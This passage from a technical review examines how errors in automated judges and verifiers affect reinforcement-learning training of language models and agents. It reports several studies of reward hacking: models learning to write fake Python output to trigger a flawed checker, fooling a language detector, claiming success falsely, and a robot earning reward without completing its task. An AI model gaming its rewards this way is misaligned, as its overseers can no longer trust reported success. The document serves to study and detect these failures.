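In reinforcement learning, a wrong verdict changes the agent itself, whereas in an evaluation it distorts a published number that a developer can correct later. Lù and colleagues expected false successes to do more harm in training than false failures. To test such claims, researchers take a checker that is almost always right, such as a suite of unit tests, and corrupt its verdicts at chosen rates. They train a model on the corrupted verdicts, then measure its performance with the uncorrupted checker. Nearly all of these experiments use short maths or programming problems, because those have reliable checkers.

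### How GRPO uses verdicts

Most of the experiments use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm for language models. It works in four steps:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same task, often eight.
2. The judge gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a rejection.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The outcome is the attempt's advantage.
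4. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

If two of eight attempts pass, the mean reward is 0.25, so before the division each passing attempt gets +0.75 and each rejected one gets −0.25. If all eight get the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

Suppose the judge in the running example supplies the rewards for training the weak agent. On average, a successful attempt earns 0.80, a failed one earns 0.10 and the whole group earns 0.17. Subtracting the group mean leaves +0.63 for a success and −0.07 for a failure. A perfect judge would give +0.90 and −0.10, so this judge shrinks both values by a factor of 0.70, which is its J. Subtracting the mean cancels the false-success rate because that rate adds the same 0.10 to the expected reward of every attempt.

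Dividing by the standard deviation changes this result, because wrong verdicts also affect how much the rewards vary. In large groups, the average advantage of a success over a failure becomes:

J / √[judged rate × (1 − judged rate)]

The ratio of this quantity to its value for a perfect judge is the Matthews correlation described earlier. The judge in the running example therefore gives the weak agent 56% of the full signal and the stronger agent 70%. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) likewise finds that J alone scales the signal when the algorithm skips the division, and that the division adds a second effect.

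The second effect makes the two kinds of error unequal. The table compares two judges that both have a J of 0.5, and gives each one's signal as a share of a perfect judge's.

| Agent's true success rate | Judge passes half of all failures | Judge rejects half of all successes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.69 | 0.30 |

False successes weaken the signal more than false failures when success is rare, because there are more failures to misjudge. The reverse is true when success is common.

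### Positive, zero and negative J

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use the sign of J to predict how training will end. If J is positive, failed attempts become steadily rarer, and errors only slow this down. If J is zero, the model drifts without improving. If J is negative, training makes the model worse until it nearly always fails.

The experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, on about 10,000 Python problems, with eight attempts per problem and five runs per setting. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

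| False-success rate | False-failure rate | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results follow the predicted order, and even a J of 0.3 produced some learning. The collapse at a J of −0.1 may be partly an artefact. Rad and colleagues note that a deteriorating model may write answers that exceed the length limit, and the training software scores these as failures, which lowers J further.

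The experiment doesn't confirm that errors only slow learning, because training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind the clean one. The prediction also assumes that training has no penalty for moving too far from the original model, but many developers add one. Rad and colleagues show that training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance. Errors weaken the reward signal, so training settles at a lower success rate, and further training doesn't recover the loss.

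Rad and colleagues also estimate that training with a judge whose J is 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect judge. Their estimate leaves out the effect of the division. Based on the table of signal strengths, training could take more than three times as many steps if the agent succeeds 10% of the time and most of the judge's errors are false successes.

The two settings with a J of 0.3 differ in the direction the formula predicts for a model that rarely succeeds. For large groups, the formula gives the judge with only false failures more than twice the signal of the other judge at the start of training. In groups of eight, the advantage is much smaller. If every problem had a 12.8% success rate, 73% of the groups graded by the judge with only false failures would contain no passes and so provide no signal, while only 9% of the other judge's groups would provide no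 signal. Including these groups, the judge with only false failures starts with about 33% of the full signal and the other judge with about 27%.

*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports a similar difference at lower error rates. Averaged over six benchmarks and three runs, the accuracy of a GRPO-trained model fell from 48.4% to 47.8% with 10% false failures and to 46.8% with 10% false successes.

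Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, goes further and argues that GRPO entirely cancels the main effect of random errors. Randomly reversed verdicts bring the average rewards for successes and failures closer together, and Hou argues that dividing by the spread moves them apart again. The argument fails because GRPO normalises the verdicts in each group, whose spread includes the errors, rather than the average rewards. With 10% of verdicts reversed and the 18% success rate at which Hou's model started, the formula gives 72% of the full signal.

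The loss may still have little practical effect, because the optimizer, the part of the software that sets the size of each update, partly compensates for a weak signal. In Hou's two runs with 10% of verdicts reversed, a one-billion-parameter model kept 91% and 106% of the improvement it made on school maths with clean rewards. With 30% reversed, it kept 61% and 83%. Reversing 10% of verdicts did far more damage when Hou used the checker to pick the best of 32 answers, removing 43% of the possible gain. Training averages over many verdicts, but a single false success can make the checker pick a wrong answer.

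### Twenty-five pairs of error rates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on a set of basic Python problems with 25 combinations of the two error rates. The reward was the share of unit tests that a program passed. Without added errors, the best score during training averaged 0.900, up from 0.487 before training. These are four of the 25 combinations:

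| False-failure rate | False-success rate | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0.896 |
| 5% | 50% | 0.878 |
| 50% | 15% | 0.860 |
| 15% | 50% | 0.886 |

The first pair of rows seems to show that false successes are worse, and the second pair seems to show the opposite. Each score comes from a single random seed, so chance could explain both differences. Plesner and colleagues also warn that the grid can't show which error is worse in general, because of how they added the errors.

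For each group of 16 attempts, the experiment decided at random whether to apply false failures and, separately, whether to apply false successes. If only false failures were applied, every attempt in the group got zero, and if only false successes were applied, every attempt got full marks. In both cases the rewards were identical, so the model learned nothing from the group. If both were applied, the rewards were reversed. Swapping the two error rates doesn't change the chance that a group's rewards are identical, reversed or left as they were. Because errors applied to whole groups, the grid also never tests what happens when a judge passes one failed attempt and rejects the others. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) cites the paper as advising developers to prioritise precision, but the grid can't support that advice.

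Losing training signal can do little harm. With a 50% false-failure rate and a 5% false-success rate, half of the groups gave the model no training signal, but its best score was almost the same as with clean rewards. The problems were easy enough that the remaining groups still contained plenty of successes.

With both error rates at 50%, J is zero, yet the score still reached 0.781. This is consistent with Rad and colleagues because the added errors didn't affect the −0.25 penalty for answers without a proper code block, so the model could still learn to format its answers.

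In their main experiment, Plesner and colleagues reversed all the rewards in a random share of groups. Scores late in training stayed within one point of the result with uncorrupted rewards when up to 20% of groups were reversed, and were about two points lower at 30%. With 20% reversed, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the loss could be larger than one point.

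Reversing the rewards for 10% of individual attempts lowered the best score by 3.6 points, compared with 0.9 points for reversing 10% of whole groups. Reversing a whole group points its update in exactly the wrong direction, but the correct groups outweigh it. Reversing individual attempts changes which ones look best within a group. Agent judges make mistakes on individual runs, so the whole-group result doesn't show that a judge can acceptably be wrong 20% of the time. The result for individual attempts comes from only two seeds, but a second model showed the same pattern.

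### Errors that a model can learn to cause

All of these errors were random and redrawn each time, so the model could neither cause nor avoid them. Real judges, however, repeat many of their mistakes. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects to testing with random errors because most rule-based checkers give the same answer the same verdict every time.

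In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues compared random grading errors with systematic ones, which depend on what the model writes. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, adding one flaw at a time to a correct checker. The table shows each model's accuracy on 500 new problems after training. Before training, the models' accuracies were 21% and 16%.

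| Flaw in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common maths format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

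A checker that passed half of all wrong answers at random did little harm, but one that passed every answer containing "python" left models unable to do the task. They learned to write Python-like code followed by a made-up output. When the trigger word was "Certainly", the models mostly put it in front of an ordinary calculation, so many answers were still right. In both cases, the models could earn the reward without the right answer.

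A judge's false-success rate can start low and rise to 100% during training. Suppose 20% of attempts succeed, 4% fail but contain a phrase that the judge always passes, and 76% fail without it. The judge passes every success and 5% of failures, so its J is 0.95. The group mean is 0.24, so the successes and the failures with the phrase both get an advantage of +0.76, while the other failures get −0.24. If training increases the two rewarded groups in proportion until the other failures disappear, 83% of attempts will succeed and 17% will fail with the phrase. The judge will then pass every failure, J will be zero and learning will stop. If the phrase is easier to learn than the task, the final share of failures will be higher.

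When the checker passed answers close to the right one, the false-success rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 training steps. Egashira and colleagues then narrowed the flaw so that the checker passed near misses only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. The initial false-success rate was lower, but the final results were worse, especially for OLMo. A low false-success rate on the original model's answers is therefore not enough to show that a judge is safe to train on.

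To find out which flaws cause collapse, the researchers trained 51 more models, each with a different three-word phrase that the checker always passed. The outcome depended on how common the phrase was before training and whether answers containing it were right more or less often than others. Common phrases that went with wrong answers led to collapse. Phrases that went with right answers led to a plateau, even when they were fairly rare. Rare phrases that went with wrong answers usually disappeared. The flaw also had to be reliable, since the models didn't learn to exploit it when the checker passed "python" answers only half the time.

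Systematic false failures were much less harmful, because the models learned to avoid them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo learned to fool the language detector by adding repetitive words. But a model can't avoid a false failure that depends on the task. If a checker rejects every answer in some subject, the model gets no signal for that subject.

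The random-error results in the table also suggest that false successes are not always worse than false failures. Rejecting half of the right answers lowered OLMo's score by 13.5 points, while passing half of the wrong ones lowered it by 6.1. The formula may explain this difference, because a model that is right most of the time loses more signal to false failures. But false successes hurt Qwen slightly more, so the formula can't be the whole explanation.

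Repeated false successes don't always lead to collapse. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) used the flaws already present in a public set of programming tests. One group of models trained on the original tests, about three per problem, and another on about 100 extra tests per problem. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but models trained on them did only 0.2 points worse on new problems, and Zhang found a loss of more than 0.75 points unlikely. The share of false successes didn't grow over 400 steps, or in a follow-up twice as long.

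The likely reason is that the mistakes had little in common. In the largest category of false successes, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the models had no single trick to learn. But the models were small, and a more capable one might find a trick they missed.

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the harm depends less on how often a judge errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. The experiments described here support this, but it gives developers little help in choosing a judge, because they often learn that an error is exploitable only when a model exploits it. The findings on phrases are more useful. A developer could label a sample of the agent's runs before training, look for habits that often lead to false successes, and check whether runs with those habits usually fail.

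Occasionally using a correct checker also helps. When Egashira and colleagues used one for every tenth training step, models that would have stopped improving mostly recovered. Preventing the "python" collapse took a correct checker on every second step. Each step involved 256 attempts, so this would be very expensive for an agent whose runs need human review.

### Learning only from rejections

Some checkers are reliable when they reject an answer but not when they accept one. A program that fails a valid unit test is certainly wrong, but one that passes a few tests may still have bugs. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes NOPO, a method that learns only from the rejections.

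NOPO makes rejected attempts less likely and never directly rewards a pass. Penalizing failures doesn't specify what the model should do instead, so the method has two safeguards. It weakens the penalty once an attempt is less likely than it was under the original model. It also multiplies each update by the share of attempts in the group that passed, so a group with no passes has no effect.

Xu and colleagues compared NOPO with GRPO on programming, logic and maths problems. With Qwen3-4B, NOPO solved an average of 52.9% of problems within 16 attempts, compared with 48.9% for GRPO and 46.9% for the untrained model. But the results on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, depend heavily on the number of attempts:

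| Training | Solved in 1 attempt | Within 16 attempts | Within 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

NOPO seems to preserve a wider variety of solutions, which is useful if a reliable checker can later pick the right one. But an agent that books a table or edits a customer's account usually gets only one attempt. GRPO was much better on single attempts, even though a fifth of its passing grades were wrong when measured before training.

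The method also needs a judge that catches most failures. On olympiad maths problems, the model judged its own answers and flagged only about one failure in ten. NOPO scored less than a point above GRPO with Qwen3-4B and about half a point below it with Qwen3-8B.

An agent judge can look one-sided just because success is rare. The running judge seems to suit NOPO because its rejections are nearly always right for the weak agent. But as the agent improved, more of the rejected runs would be successes, and NOPO would train the agent to avoid them. A developer would have to keep checking the rejections during training.

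### When each error does more harm on long agent runs

False successes are most dangerous when they share a feature that the agent can produce at will. This could be a confident claim that the task is done, or stopping one step before the end, as in the cereal task. Either habit could earn false successes across many tasks, unlike the unrelated bugs in Zhang's programs. Whether an agent would learn such a habit depends on how reliably the judge marks it as a success. A judge that can check the final state should make this error less often.

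False failures matter most when a group contains at most one success. Hou's model initially solved 0.08% of problems with one prompt, so even with a perfect checker, 99.4% of groups of eight would have contained no success to learn from. A strict judge makes this problem worse. If an agent succeeds on 2% of its runs at a long task, about 15% of groups of eight will contain a success. If the judge rejects 46% of successes, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in the web-agent re-test, only about 8% of groups will contain a success that the judge passes. The developer would need almost twice as many runs to collect the same number of correctly rewarded successes, and long runs are expensive.

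A more lenient judge might not help. Even with Opus 5.5's false-success rate of 3%, about 73% of the attempts passed in this example would be failures. The effects of those failures will tend to average out over long enough training if they have nothing in common, but if most of them share a habit, the agent will earn more total reward from that habit than from real success. Starting with easier tasks or giving the agent better instructions would address both problems by raising the success rate. Hou improved the instructions by adding three worked examples to the prompt, which raised the success rate to 18% and gave 80% of groups a useful signal.

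GRPO's arithmetic applies to any task where each attempt gets a single verdict, including long agent runs. The measured tolerances, such as 20% of groups reversed, probably don't apply to long agent runs, because they come from short answers, mostly small models and errors redrawn at random. In a long agent run, hundreds of steps may share one verdict. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and the review found no training studies of agentic verification. Experiments that reward agents with actual judges' verdicts test more directly which errors agents learn to exploit.

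## Training agents on the verdicts of real judges

The simplest way to train on a judge's verdicts is to fine-tune the agent only on the runs that the judge passes. For the weak agent in the running example, this reduces the share of failures in the training set from 90% to 53%.

If the judge's error rates stay the same, the training set gets cleaner as the agent improves. The table gives the counts for 10,000 runs:

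| True success rate | Good runs kept | Failed runs kept | Good runs lost | Failures in the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 900 | 200 | 53% |
| 30% | 2,400 | 700 | 600 | 23% |
| 50% | 4,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 11% |
| 80% | 6,400 | 200 | 1,600 | 3% |

The data are therefore worst in the first round, when the agent most needs good examples. One way to avoid this is to collect runs from a stronger agent. *CUA-Universe* collected runs from a large model, Kimi K2.5, and trained a nine-billion-parameter model on the 4,923 that passed the judge. If the error rate from the audit described earlier holds, only about 50 of these runs fall short of full success.

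The same judge model, GPT-5.4, also scores the benchmark on which the trained model gained 39.3 points. Any behavior that the judge wrongly accepts could therefore enter the training data and then raise the test score. The gain was 16.8 points on OSWorld, where grading by scripts makes the test more independent. But that figure compares the trained model with one limited to the graphical interface, so some of the gain may come from access to commands.

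### How false failures narrow the data

If a judge rejects some kinds of successful solution more often than others, its false failures skew the training set as well as shrink it. Suppose half of an agent's successes are conventional and half are unusual, and the judge passes 95% of the conventional ones and 65% of the unusual ones. Its recall is 80%, but 59% of the successes it keeps are conventional. If each new agent's successes have the same mix as its training data, a second round of filtering raises that share to 68%, and a third raises it to 76%. The judge's recall would rise to 85% by the third round, because the agent would produce fewer of the unusual solutions the judge tends to reject.

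Filtering training runs with the OSWorld script that rejected a language change made with shell commands would leave only solutions that used Chrome's menus. A judge can also skew the training data towards easy tasks, for example if it reliably recognises success only when the result is visible on the last screen.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Themis*, tested filtering on 15,110 runs from Android apps. Their judge, also called OS-Themis, uses separate model calls to pick out milestones in the run, check each milestone against screenshots, look for gaps in the evidence and give the verdict. Fine-tuning on all the runs made two Qwen3-VL agents worse than before training. Fine-tuning on only the runs that OS-Themis passed raised their AndroidWorld scores by 6.9 and 5.0 points, more than filtering with either of two simpler judges did.

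This is good evidence that filtering helps, but it doesn't show which error matters more, because OS-Themis made fewer errors of both kinds than the simpler judges on a separate set of 1,409 runs, with the same large model behind each judge. A strict filter can discard nearly all the good runs without producing a cleaner set. A variant of OS-Themis without the final call passed a run only if every milestone was verified. It recognised only 5% of successes, and its precision was 89.7%, compared with 92.8% for the full system.

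Filtering also ignores the rejected runs, whereas reinforcement learning uses them to make failed behaviour less likely. *ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on OSWorld tasks in Chrome, Thunderbird and VLC. An agent fine-tuned once on filtered runs reached 22.4%. Collecting and filtering new runs as the agent changed raised this to 24.5%, and reinforcement learning reached 27.2%.

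### Four rewards for the same phone agent

Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to test whether more accurate judges produce better agents. They trained UI-TARS-7B, a small agent that works from screenshots, on AndroidWorld's easy tasks with GRPO. They changed only the source of the reward, which was either AndroidWorld's rule-based checker or their simple baseline judge running on one of three models. The checker then graded each agent's checkpoints, saved every 50 steps up to step 300.

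The error counts below follow from the published precision and recall on 205 AndroidWorld runs, of which people judged 78 successful.

| Reward | Accuracy | False successes / false failures | Easy tasks, best checkpoint | All tasks, best checkpoint | All tasks, final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 94.6% | 1 / 10 | 54.6% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 11 / 5 | 45.4% | 30.2% | 30.2% |
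| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 4 / 19 | 42.6% | 27.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 18 / 5 | 39.9% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

GPT-5.2 and Qwen are the most useful judges to compare because they are equally accurate, but GPT-5.2 has higher precision and makes more false failures, while Qwen makes more false successes. On the easy tasks, the agent trained with GPT-5.2 led by 2.7 points at the best checkpoint. Wang and colleagues call this suggestive evidence that false successes do more harm. But the lead amounts to five of the 183 attempts at each checkpoint, and if those attempts were independent, chance could produce a gap of about ten points in either direction. On the full task set, the two agents tied at the final checkpoint.

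The study's three random seeds vary the test tasks but not the training, so they don't measure how much the results would change if the researchers repeated the training. The reported computing time implies only one training run per reward. Choosing the best of six checkpoints on the test itself adds more noise. The formula for random errors would predict a near tie, with 78% of the full training signal for Qwen and 76% for GPT-5.2.

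The rule-based reward has an unfair advantage because the same checker also gives the final grades. People disagreed with the checker on 11 of the 205 runs. An agent trained on its verdicts can learn its quirks and get credit for them, while an agent trained on another judge may lose credit for work that people would accept. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the rule-based result as an upper bound. Its nine-point lead over GPT-5-mini overstates the harm from that judge's errors by an unknown amount.

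The four agents rank in the same order as the accuracy of the rewards they were trained on, except for the tied pair. A random order would put the checker first and GPT-5-mini second one time in twelve, and the checker already had an advantage. The results are consistent with better judges training better agents, but one environment and four training runs are too few to show how strong the relationship is.

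### Voting and stricter rewards

Yang and colleagues compared several ways of using one judge model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, as the reward to train a similar agent. The counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall, which are consistent with a labelled sample containing 47 successes. The last column shows the trained agent's success rate on the Chrome, Thunderbird and VLC tasks.

| Judge design | Successes passed (of 47) | Failures passed | Precision | Agent after training |
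|---|---|---|---|---|
| All screenshots | 29 | 25 | 53.7% | 25.6% |
| All screenshots and the agent's responses | 35 | 44 | 44.3% | 24.0% |
| All screenshots, four votes that must all be passes | 24 | 15 | 61.5% | 27.2% |

The agent scored higher when the judge's precision was higher and its recall lower. Voting removed ten false successes and five true ones, and the agent improved. Yang and colleagues conclude that false successes do more harm in training than false failures. However, the differences are small. One agent's scores on the full OSWorld benchmark typically varied by about a point between repeated tests, and this comparison uses only part of the benchmark.

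Showing the judge the agent's responses may be particularly harmful because an agent can easily learn to claim success. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a larger agent in the UI-TARS series that judged its own work on open-ended web tasks, using the full text history, including its responses, and the last five screenshots. Reinforcement learning raised its Online-Mind2Web score from 83.7% to 88.2%, but the training also included tasks with checkable answers, so the gain is only weak evidence of the judge's accuracy.

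The best design in the table had a precision of only 61.5%, so nearly two in five rewarded runs in the labelled sample were failures. Even so, the agent's success rate on OSWorld rose from 17.7% to 20.2% after it trained on generated tasks and then on the test tasks, with the judge as the only source of reward.

The agent's average score on OSWorld rose after training, but it did worse on the 30 of 369 tasks that are impossible, where the correct response is to say so. The published rates imply that it correctly gave up on about 90% of these before training and 70% afterwards, while its success on the possible tasks rose from 11.3% to 15.8%. Yang and colleagues suggest that false successes made the agent overconfident, or that the judge knew too little about the software to recognise an impossible task.

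Reinforcement learning experiments with OS-Themis used another pair of rewards with opposite errors. One came from OS-Themis running on a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and the other from a judge named after ZeroGUI, running on the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B. The error rates below are derived from the judges' published results on mobile runs.

| Reward | Accuracy | False-success rate | False-failure rate | 4B agent after training | 8B agent after training |
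|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Themis, small model | 85.6% | 7% | 21% | 50.9% | 53.4% |
| ZeroGUI-style judge, large model | 82.5% | 26% | 10% | 46.1% | 51.7% |

Before training, the agents scored 45.3% and 47.6% on AndroidWorld. Both scored higher after training with the stricter reward than with the other one, but the difference was only five or six tasks out of 116 for the smaller agent and two for the larger one. The stricter reward also had the higher Youden's J (0.72 compared with 0.64), so its advantage may not come from precision. The comparison also isn't a fair test of ZeroGUI, because Li and colleagues describe their version as using the last two screenshots, whereas Yang and colleagues gave their judge all of them and found that a single final screenshot worked poorly.

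### Picking the best attempt is an easier job

A judge that is good at choosing the best of several attempts may still provide poor rewards for training. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained two judges that read a coding agent's run and return a probability of success. When each judge picked one of 32 attempts per issue, judge A raised the share of issues resolved by 4.7 percentage points and judge B by 4.5. When the judges' scores were used as rewards for reinforcement learning, judge A produced steady improvement, but judge B made training collapse.

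Picking the best attempt depends only on which one gets the top score, but training uses every score. Suppose a judge gives two successes 0.95 and 0.30, and two failures 0.70 and 0.60. The top-scoring attempt is a success. But the mean score is 0.64, so GRPO would make the success that scored 0.30 less likely and the failure that scored 0.70 more likely.

The judges did differ on two other measurements. A's AUROC was higher by 0.095, and its calibration error was about a third of B's. Shum and colleagues argue that both properties matter for training. A was better on both, so the experiment can't separate their effects, but I suspect ranking, which AUROC measures, matters more. GRPO and similar algorithms compare each score with others in its group, so adding 0.2 to every score would harm calibration but leave the training signal unchanged. Calibration would matter if the errors varied between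 attempts at the same task.

The final judge, SWE-RM, worked best when combined with unit tests. An attempt that passed the tests earned 1 plus the judge's score, and a completed attempt that failed them earned only the score. Since the score lies between 0 and 1, a failed attempt could never rank above one that passed. The score still separated attempts with the same test result, which provided a training signal even when all attempts at a task failed.

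| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated judge | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the combined reward reached 54.8% and tests alone reached 51.8%. The difference of 15 issues out of 500 could be chance, but the combined reward led on all four benchmarks in the table. The poorly calibrated judge did far worse on all of them. Calling it "poorly calibrated" is a little misleading, because it also had a lower AUROC and was trained on only 5,000 examples, compared with about 100,000 for SWE-RM.

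### When judged success and real success separate

A judge's error rates can change during training, as they did in the decimal arithmetic experiments. *LiteGUI* (2026) reports 81% precision and 95% recall for a judge of an agent's plans, but cautions that such figures don't rule out reward hacking, in which an agent learns to earn the reward without doing the task. Detecting reward hacking requires a second measure of success that isn't used in training.

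A judge's verdicts are easy to check when the robot is simulated, because the simulator records what happened. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a simulated robot trained to assemble a nut, with a vision-language model as the judge. The reward from the judge rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

Hacking can also happen alongside real progress, in which case the success rate alone won't reveal it. *CriticHack* (2026) examines robots trained on learned reward models, which score videos of their attempts. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey, this training raised one robot's success rate by 10.2 points and the rate at which it acted on the wrong object by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own signal raised success with no significant increase in wrong-object failures (1.6 points). *CriticHack*'s main experiments cover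 two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward.

A similar split appears in chatbot training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), chatbots trained on judges that reasoned before scoring eventually earned nearly the highest possible reward, and a stronger judge also rated them as improved. Chatbots trained on judges that didn't reason showed severe reward hacking. The training judge's score alone couldn't reveal this difference. The stronger judge is also a model, so it could share some of the training judge's mistakes.

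One response is to update the judge along with the agent. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) cites WebRL, which trains its reward model on runs from the current web agent, but says that keeping judges reliable under sustained training is still an open problem.

Developers without a simulator can estimate the judge's precision at each checkpoint by labeling a random sample of the runs it passed. If the judge's error rates hold steady, its precision should rise as the agent improves. In the running example, where the judge has 80% recall and a 10% false-success rate, precision should go from 47% to 77% as the agent's true success rate rises from 10% to 30%. If precision were only 50% at a 30% success rate, and recall were unchanged, the false-success rate would have risen to 34%. Precision that barely changes while the agent improves can therefore be a sign that the judge's false-success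 rate is rising.
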